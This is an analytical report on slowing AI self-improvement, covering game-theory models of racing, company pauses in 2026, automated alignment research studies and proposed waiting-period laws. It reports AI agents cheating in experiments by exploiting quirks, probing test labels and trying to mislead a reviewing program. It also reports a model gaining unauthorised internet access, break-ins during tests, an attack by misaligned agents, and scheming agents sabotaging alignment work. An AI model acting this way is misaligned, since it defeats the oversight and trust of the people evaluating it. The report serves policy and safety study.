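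Anthropic calls the strategy behind the policy a "race to the top". It builds leading models and shows that responsible practices are possible, so that competitors will copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that this also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. Anthropic can point to some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. But companies that copy one another's good rules may also copy the decision to relax them.

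A promise to pause matters most when competitors are tempted to continue, and Anthropic cited that situation when it withdrew its promise. Whether a company should still pause in that situation depends on how much danger its own work adds.

### When is it a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Some of the people Conitzer met at the FAR.AI event compared the problem to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. Others, including the researcher Geoffrey Irving, disagreed. Conitzer built a small model to find out when the comparison holds.

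Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts gains 1. Each process also does expected damage r to both players, so if both start, each suffers 2r. One player's payoffs are:

| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff from −r to 1 − 2r if the other player starts, and from 0 to 1 − r if the other holds back. The gain is 1 − r in both cases, so starting is better for each player whenever r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, and when r is above 1/2 this is worse than the 0 each would get if neither started. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

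Conitzer works through three values:

| r | Both start | Only one starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | Both start and both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | Neither starts |

At r = 3/4, somebody has to enforce an agreement to hold back, because a player who is certain that the other will keep it still gains 1/4 by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1/4 would be enough if every breach were detected. If only half were detected, the penalty would have to exceed 1/2.

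At r = 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, so there is nothing to enforce. Most people at the event thought r was much higher. If they are right and the risks add up, the companies are mistaken about the danger rather than trapped by competition, and better evidence would help more than a treaty.

### The flammable house

The risks from separate RSI processes might not add together. If RSI either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which, a second process adds no danger, so both players suffer r whether one or both of them start.

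Conitzer compares this to two people who rent the two halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like burning candles. If the house is flammable, a candle in either half will burn down the whole building. Someone living there alone would never take the risk, but a tenant whose neighbour already burns candles may as well enjoy some too.

With r = 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the other does. A player who holds back gets 0 if the other also holds back, but −3/2 if the other starts. Each player therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. This game, known as a Stag Hunt, has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both start. In either one, neither player would gain by changing their choice alone.

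Conitzer suggests that people might drift into the worse outcome even though doing nothing is an option. The tenants have always burned tiny candles without harm, and when the shop has only huge ones left, each still expects the other to light one. AI companies have similarly got used to everyone pushing ahead.

The tenants can avoid this without anyone punishing them, as long as each is sure enough that the other will hold back. The greater the danger, the less assurance they need. If a tenant thinks the other will start with probability p, holding back yields −rp on average and starting yields 1 − r, so holding back is better when p is below 1 − 1/r. At r = 3/2 that limit is one third, so the tenant must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. At r = 10 the limit is 90 per cent, so a tenant should hold back even if the other will probably start, provided that probability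 is below 90 per cent, because even a small chance of avoiding the disaster is worth more than the gain from starting.

This suggests a problem with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's argument that the danger will exist whether or not it stops resembles the tenant's argument about candles. But however great the danger, the company accepts a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about all its competitors. In this game, that standard would be sensible if r were just above 1. At r = 1.1, for example, a player would have to be more than 90 per cent sure. The more catastrophic Anthropic thinks RSI could be, the less evidence about its competitors it should need.

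In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither wants to slow down without assurance about the other. He too seems to be describing a Stag Hunt, because that assurance would not help in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who knows the other will hold back still has the same reason not to. If the companies really would slow down once they trusted each other, their problem is easier to solve than they think.

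Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in September that could provide some of the necessary assurance. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek wider cooperation with authoritarian ones. Evaluators could tell competitors whether a company was keeping to a limit, if the company let them publish enough of their findings.

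Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between his two versions. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first, the same calculation gives a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, holding back is best whatever the other player does.

### What the model leaves out

In the game, each player decides once whether to start RSI. Conitzer admits that RSI may have no distinct starting point, although people could create one by defining a red line. Unlike the players, real companies can watch each other and restart their own work if a competitor breaks an agreement, which makes restraint easier to sustain as long as they can see the breach.

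The players also agree about r, but real developers do not. Suppose one company thinks r is 1/4 and another thinks it is 3/2. The optimist starts. The pessimist still holds back if the risks add up, but starts too if they overlap completely. In that case, one optimistic company could draw in others that think the danger outweighs the benefit.

Conitzer assumes that the other player's success affects a player only through the damage r. This assumption doesn't change each player's best choice, but it does change when both lose by starting. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as insisting that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If each player loses 1/2 because the other has the technology, both lose by starting once r is above 1/4 in the version where risks add up. This makes the Prisoner's Dilemma more common,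 so fear of a rival makes enforcement more important.

The most important thing the model leaves out is that a pause is supposed to reduce r, though it achieves little without safety work. If waiting a year cut r from 3/4 to 1/4, two companies that both started afterwards would each gain 1/2 instead of losing 1/2. The companies would then have to decide when to start as well as whether to start.

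### The pauses of 2026

If unilateral restraint were always irrational, no company would have paused alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, more than once:

| Company and time | What it stopped or delayed | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability | A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
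| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's growing cyber ability | Two weeks for the deployment training; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Apparently its models' break-ins during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
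| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | A model gained unauthorised internet access | No date announced in the accounts of late November |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; it wanted a higher standard | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | It wanted to get better at detecting misuse | When detection improves |

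OpenAI gave the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic reported its summer pause on 31 August. Business Standard, writing after 30 November, describes the September pause in the past tense and reports that OpenAI said it came at a "competitive cost", but does not say when it ended. OpenAI gave customers GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, but this does not show that the pause was over by then, since the company could have trained the model before the pause.

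Most of these pauses followed a failure or a worrying test result. They may have been less of a sacrifice than they appear, because another escape could have harmed the company more than losing a few weeks did. In Conitzer's terms, the player who continued would have suffered some of the damage.

Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic has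 also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

Nothing in version 3.0 appears to have required this delay. Anthropic used the freedom to pause that it had kept, which counts in favour of the company but not of the policy. Outsiders still do not know what standard the next model must meet in January or who decides whether it has met it. Nor does delaying pretraining stop the self-improvement loop, because researchers can keep using existing models to prepare the next training run. (A separate 14-day rule restricts the use of newly trained models for this work.)

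Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to WPXI. Martin had argued that market reactions push strongly against slowing down, and AI shares did fall after Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. The rise suggests that a company can announce a short delay without an immediate collapse in its share price. But one day's trading cannot show that investors like delays, especially since Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price a week earlier.

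### Google kept releasing models

Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models in the same weeks, between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

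Freedom Bunker is openly scornful of Anthropic's proposals. A list of releases also cannot show how fast Google is training its next models or what safety work it does before a release, and Google probably began work on these models well before the autumn. But Martin reports that within a day of Amodei publishing his call to slow down, Google's leadership had agreed with it. Releasing four frontier models in about five weeks is hard to reconcile with that agreement, unless Google meant only that it would slow down if everyone did.

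This is close to the situation Anthropic feared in February, in which one developer held back while another continued. Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway, so competition evidently leaves a company some room to pause.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These are one executive's estimates, and he has an interest in showing that his company gave up a lot by delaying. The developers he compares may also have better models that they haven't released. But if his estimates are roughly right, version 3.0 requires little. A company that is only a few months ahead will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and even if it does, its duty to delay will end within those few months.

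Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American company, and at least a ninth of a lead of up to a year over Chinese developers. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it would lose about as much progress in a full six-week stop as it used to make in twelve weeks. The actual loss is probably smaller, since only pretraining is on hold.

If American companies paused together, they could stop for longer, perhaps six to 12 months, before Chinese developers caught up. They would have less time if someone stole their models' weights, so Anthropic's security work during its delay could also protect the lead that allows longer pauses.

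Faster progress would not lengthen these pauses, because a competitor moving equally fast would still close a three-month gap in three months. Safety researchers would have the same three months to understand a much more advanced system. To keep up, they would need to work faster too, and several companies hope to speed up safety research by handing much of it to AI.

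## Leaving the safety research to AI systems

The closest AI companies have to a technical plan for safe self-improvement is to have AI do the alignment research, so that safety work speeds up along with everything else. In 2023, OpenAI started a short-lived superintelligence team, Superalignment, with this plan and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was supposed to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one and have it work out how to align stronger systems.

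OpenAI had outlined the approach a year earlier. *ASI Safety*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes three steps: developers would train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, and finally train AI to do alignment research while people review the results. CeSIA calls this "not a plan but a meta plan", because future AI would have to come up with the actual plan. It still prefers an incomplete public plan to none, and notes that Redwood Research worked out some of the missing detail a year later.

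Work on the approach continued after the team ended. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic. In April 2026, he and several colleagues published a study in which AI agents worked on a problem the team had posed in 2023.

### What has to go right at each step

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out a current version of the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They are sceptical of the plan but describe it fairly.

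The process starts with Agent 0, an AI that can run experiments and write code. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Many copies of it then work with human researchers on aligning Agent 1, and together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce studying Agent 2. The cycle repeats, and people do less of the work each time.

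For this to lead safely to superintelligence, four things must be true:

- Agent 0 really is not scheming. If it is, it can sabotage the research on its successors.
- Each new agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the research needed to align it is within the current agent's abilities.
- The estimate of the risk is accurate as well as low.
- People can check the new agent's research well enough to produce an accurate estimate in the next round.

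If the second condition fails, the researchers know they have found no solution, so the developer can stop. If the third fails, the developer deploys a dangerous system believing it is safe. The outline also doesn't specify how low the risk must be or who decides, so it falls short of an explicit strategy even if every step works.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The problem in the April study was weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI that is smarter than they are, and researchers imitate this by having a small, weak model teach a larger one. The question is how much better than its teacher the student can become. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured this as the performance gap recovered:

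gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the best possible score is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible one.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task about which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 of it in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

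The agents had far more working time than two people have in a week, and the human baseline came from adjusting existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents' results also carried over unevenly to mathematics and coding. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their implementation was too simple, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were working with.

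Some agents cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher irrelevant. Others worked out the correct labels for test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents found new tricks after each fix.

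Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem whose single objective score makes it unusually well suited to automation. The company does not consider the result a sign that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents the broader task of reducing ten problems that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the results on three to five public benchmarks,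 whose test questions the agents never saw.

Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average would be 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

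The agents made progress on all ten problems, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For every problem, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is stronger evidence than the April study provided, because the methods in that study transferred less reliably. But the gains did not generalise when agents optimised for a single benchmark, so the success depended on people choosing several good benchmarks.

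Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic takes the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. It does not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods were each scored once, luck alone would typically put the best score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average.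 The human participants may also not have been the strongest people in the field.

The study raises doubts about whether people need to choose research directions. In April, the newsletter Import AI (2026) suggested that choosing them was the only meaningful human role left in the weak-to-strong experiment, where giving each agent a different starting point had helped a great deal. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. At least for problems with good benchmarks, the more important human contribution may be deciding what to measure.

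The final experiment came closest to having one AI align its successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a model would go through in a self-improvement loop.

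Cheating was rarer than in April, or at least harder to find. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, about 2.4 per cent. In most of them an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. The monitor caught no cheating in the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it was checking, so 2.4 per cent is best read as a minimum.

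### A fixed test for every update

Unlike the Anthropic experiments, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the whole cycle of finding faults, updating the model and starting again from the result. It did so with four models. In each round, automated attackers look for prompts that make the current model behave unsafely. A research agent then tries different ways of training the model to resist them, and the best acceptable version becomes the target for the next round.

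A version is acceptable only if it is safer than the current model, still answers harmless requests, and still follows instructions. For the last two requirements, Zheng and colleagues allow a small loss relative to the original model. Using the original as the baseline is important because if each version could be one point worse than the one before, scores could fall twenty points over twenty rounds without any version failing the test.

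The loop accepted between one and three updates for each model and stopped when no candidate passed. Zheng and colleagues then tried X-Teaming, an attack over several turns of conversation that the training had not included. The attack's average success rate fell from 86 to 31 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the most resistant of the four leading commercial and open models they tested. The loop also did better on nearly every safety measure than the earlier agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which repairs known safety failures with little human help.

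This is the clearest example so far of researchers fixing a rule in advance for accepting updates. But the rule protects only what it measures. It did not cover graduate-level science questions, and one model's score on them fell from 71 to 66 per cent. The loop was also much simpler than full RSI. The research agent was GPT-4o throughout, and the models that became safer never took over the research. A fixed test is harder to maintain when each generation can do things the test's designers did not foresee.

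### Research without a score

Scientists make most of their difficult decisions before there is anything to score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could make these decisions. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing for the conference.

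They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced finished papers. Their first ideas also resembled those of the human authors, but they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap".

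The agents also did little with the useful criticism they received. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

This evidence comes from only two projects, and the graders, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, have also argued publicly that AI will change society gradually. But a second test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the problems, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some. In the August study, the same model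 beat 28 researchers where it had benchmarks, but it produced poor research in these projects, where it had to judge for itself whether it had answered a question.

### Why a safety argument is harder to automate

Bowkis and colleagues explain this contrast by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as whether a program runs, while a fuzzy task has none, and experts may disagree about the result. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically wrong.

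Sycophancy is close to the crisp end, because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions, claim a wrong answer each time and count how often the model agrees. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can therefore find out within an hour that a method is bad. As MIRI's second premise implies, nobody can directly test whether a model would seize power if it had a real opportunity. Researchers have to decide how much they can infer about the real case from honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and an agent can improve its score on every such test without making that decision any easier.

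Putting the evidence together is a second fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which suggests that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is initially one in five, and that each paper's finding is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about one in 4,000. If they all depend on the same assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, it falls only to one in nine. A safety assessment that wrongly treated them as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper were correct on its own terms.

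People make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes would be harder to spot in research by AI:

1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. AI makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
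3. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to be wrong in the same way.
4. They produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between results become harder to see.
5. An argument for the safety of a superintelligence might use concepts that no person can follow.

All of this could happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later work would expose the errors, but in safety research a developer might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

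Developers could try to make agents better at fuzzy tasks. One way is to train them on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. But confirming that it has requires someone who can grade the harder task, which was the original difficulty. Another way is to break a hard question into easier ones, or to have two AIs debate it so that a person only needs to judge the decisive point. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods are promising, but say that existing versions do not handle correlated evidence and still leave some difficult judgements to people. They suggest testing the methods on questions that an expert can answer and a non-expert cannot, so that there is at least a known answer to compare with.

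### Errors over twenty generations

The plan repeats the same step many times, so a small risk at each step can add up. Suppose each generation has a 2 per cent chance of passing on a serious flaw that nobody detects. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 generations avoid this is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. For that probability to reach 90 per cent, the risk at each generation would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

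A 2 per cent risk per generation could arise if one generation in five introduces a serious flaw and a checker misses one flaw in ten. A second, independent checker that also misses one in ten would reduce the risk to 0.2 per cent. But the checkers may share blind spots with each other and with the AI that made the mistake. The table shows the chance that all 20 generations succeed if no AI checker can see a given share of the flaws and each checker independently misses a tenth of the rest.

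| Flaws no AI checker can see | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 96% |
| One in ten | 46% | 64% |
| One in two | 10% | 12% |

If every checker misses the same half of the flaws, adding a second one hardly helps. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern suggests that a developer should look for a different kind of checker, such as a person or a model with different training, before adding more copies of the one it has.

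The calculation could be too pessimistic. A later generation might discover an inherited flaw and repair it. The risks may also not be independent. If the 2 per cent is the chance that the whole method has a fatal blind spot shared by every generation, all 20 succeed with a probability of 98 per cent, but no later generation would notice the blind spot if there were one. Nobody has measured these rates for alignment research, so a developer that relies on the plan cannot yet say which calculation applies.

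### The last human step

Conitzer has a more basic objection to automating all of the research. If people build an AI to do the alignment work and then take no further part, building that AI is "the last bit of alignment work we do". Everything afterwards depends on whether that AI is aligned. People would therefore still have to solve a version of the alignment problem in advance, with no later chance to correct the answer.

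The only exception he considers is an AI that could faithfully simulate people and consult the simulations, which nobody can build today. A less faithful simulation would rely on the AI's own model of what people want, and the accuracy of that model is part of what is in doubt. He also points out that in the past two years leading models have developed several kinds of safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. People no longer involved in the research would not have been there to notice these failures.

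Conitzer may overstate how much the last step has to achieve. An AI researcher that is honest about its uncertainty and looks hard for its own faults could improve on an imperfect start, so people would not need to settle every question about human values first. But they would need to know that the AI had those qualities, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get fuzzy judgements of this kind wrong.

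### What partial automation gains

Defenders of automated research mostly reply that people do not have to leave safety research. Wen and colleagues argue that alignment has more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them, and that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from vaguer ones that need human judgement. If agents take over the well-specified work, people can concentrate on the rest. Conitzer agrees that some help from capable AI is a good idea.

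Suppose safety researchers spend 60 per cent of their time on well-specified problems and 40 per cent on questions of judgement. If agents take over the well-specified problems and researchers spend 20 per cent of their time reviewing the agents' work, they have 80 per cent left for judgement, twice as much as before. Agents can also run experiments that nobody would have had time for, and they record their failures, which human researchers rarely publish. Wen and colleagues hope that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents for fuzzier tasks.

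This is a good reason to use AI in safety research now, but a weaker reason to expect safety to keep up with capability. AI also helps capability research, and probably helps it more, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since the harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and each experiment would then take much longer than half an hour.

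Human reviewers can also work only so fast. METR and Redwood's investigators already had to rely on AI agents they considered unreliable to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. If agents produce a year's worth of safety research in a week and people need two months to check it, a developer that builds its next model in six weeks will be relying on work that nobody has finished checking. Partial automation saves useful time only if the developer is willing to wait for the reviewers.

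## Waiting periods and capability limits proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would keep a new model out of the research on its successors for two or three months, which would restrict how often models can improve. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on levels of capability that none of them will pass until their safeguards are good enough.

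Pressure for such measures had been growing inside AI companies since July, when 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, traces OpenAI's proposal to that letter. In September, a few days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. According to MyJoyOnline, he urged "extreme caution" and feared that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly.

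In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could now greatly reduce the risk, whereas a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

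### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay, Amodei outlines a law with five parts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises all of them, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, gives more detail on the first two:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
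2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release after a defined administrative process.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent full RSI.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

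The embedded evaluators matter for all the other proposals. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October.

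Anthropic's right to remove confidential material made METR's assessment of the company's research pace hard to check. The same right would do less harm when enforcing a waiting period. Evaluators would need to see which models the company's researchers are using, but they could publish whether the company is complying without revealing trade secrets.

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which "a qualified agency" could increase substantially. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. One advantage is that regulators would not have to decide what counts as full recursive self-improvement or measure how much of the research AI leads.

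Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Freedom Bunker reports that safety work is exempt. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, and Amodei argues that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

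### What a waiting period does to the loop

If a generation takes T days to develop and is followed by a wait of W days with no work on the next generation, at most 365/(T + W) generations fit into a year. The table applies this formula, which comes from neither company, to four speeds.

| Days per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
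| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A fixed wait removes a larger share of generations from a faster loop. A 90-day wait removes 43 per cent of generations when each takes 120 days, and 75 per cent when each takes 30 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait removes 10 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. However fast the research becomes, a 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year. In Ord's analysis, a fixed minimum time per generation prevents the capability curve from ever turning vertical.

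The wait does not limit how much better each generation is than the last. A loop with 30-day generations and a 90-day wait produces three generations a year, the same as a loop with 120-day generations and no wait. Those three generations make an eightfold improvement if each is twice as capable as the last, and a 125-fold improvement if each is five times as capable. The wait could even make each improvement larger, because a developer can collect more ideas before training the next model.

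The table also exaggerates the slowdown, because research would continue during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly less capable than the new one.

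The 60-day rule produced a total delay of just over two waiting periods, about a third of the shortest delay Amodei hoped for in September. This estimate comes from one model of a process nobody has observed, so the exact number of days means little. The explanation for the short delay is more convincing: a company can still do a lot of research with last month's AI model.

That reason becomes weaker if the loop speeds up. Suppose the rule restricts researchers to models at least 60 days old. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as in the estimate by Chan and colleagues, a 60-day-old model is about three-quarters as good as the newest one. If quality doubles every month, it is only a quarter as good. So the wait would do little today and considerably more during an intelligence explosion, when people would most need it.

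### Improvements that escape the rule

The largest gap is the use of older models, but a company might also avoid a waiting period by improving its models in small steps. The proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, and Anthropic's rule to models that advance the frontier. A company might call a 3 per cent update insignificant, but ten of them compound to a 34 per cent improvement. California's and New York's laws on internal use already have this weakness. Lawmakers could avoid it by measuring improvement from the last model that went through a waiting period.

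Anthropic's waiting period starts after training, so it doesn't specify what researchers may do with an unfinished model. The rule applies to research on future models and does not clearly cover using a new model to design better chips or make existing chips run faster, though either would let the company run more copies of the older models that do the research.

The exemption for safety work is reasonable, because the wait is supposed to give people time to study the new model, and the model may be good at helping them. But some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training with human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots more useful. A company trying to evade the rule could describe much of its research as work on reliability. Embedded evaluators could prevent some of this if staff had to register each exempt project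 before the new model worked on it.

A two-week waiting period is long enough to repeat standard tests and look into a few odd results. But METR spent 78 days assessing Anthropic's research pace, and Apollo Research has planned four months for its work at OpenAI. Two weeks is too short for similar work, and even 90 days is less than the time Apollo Research has planned.

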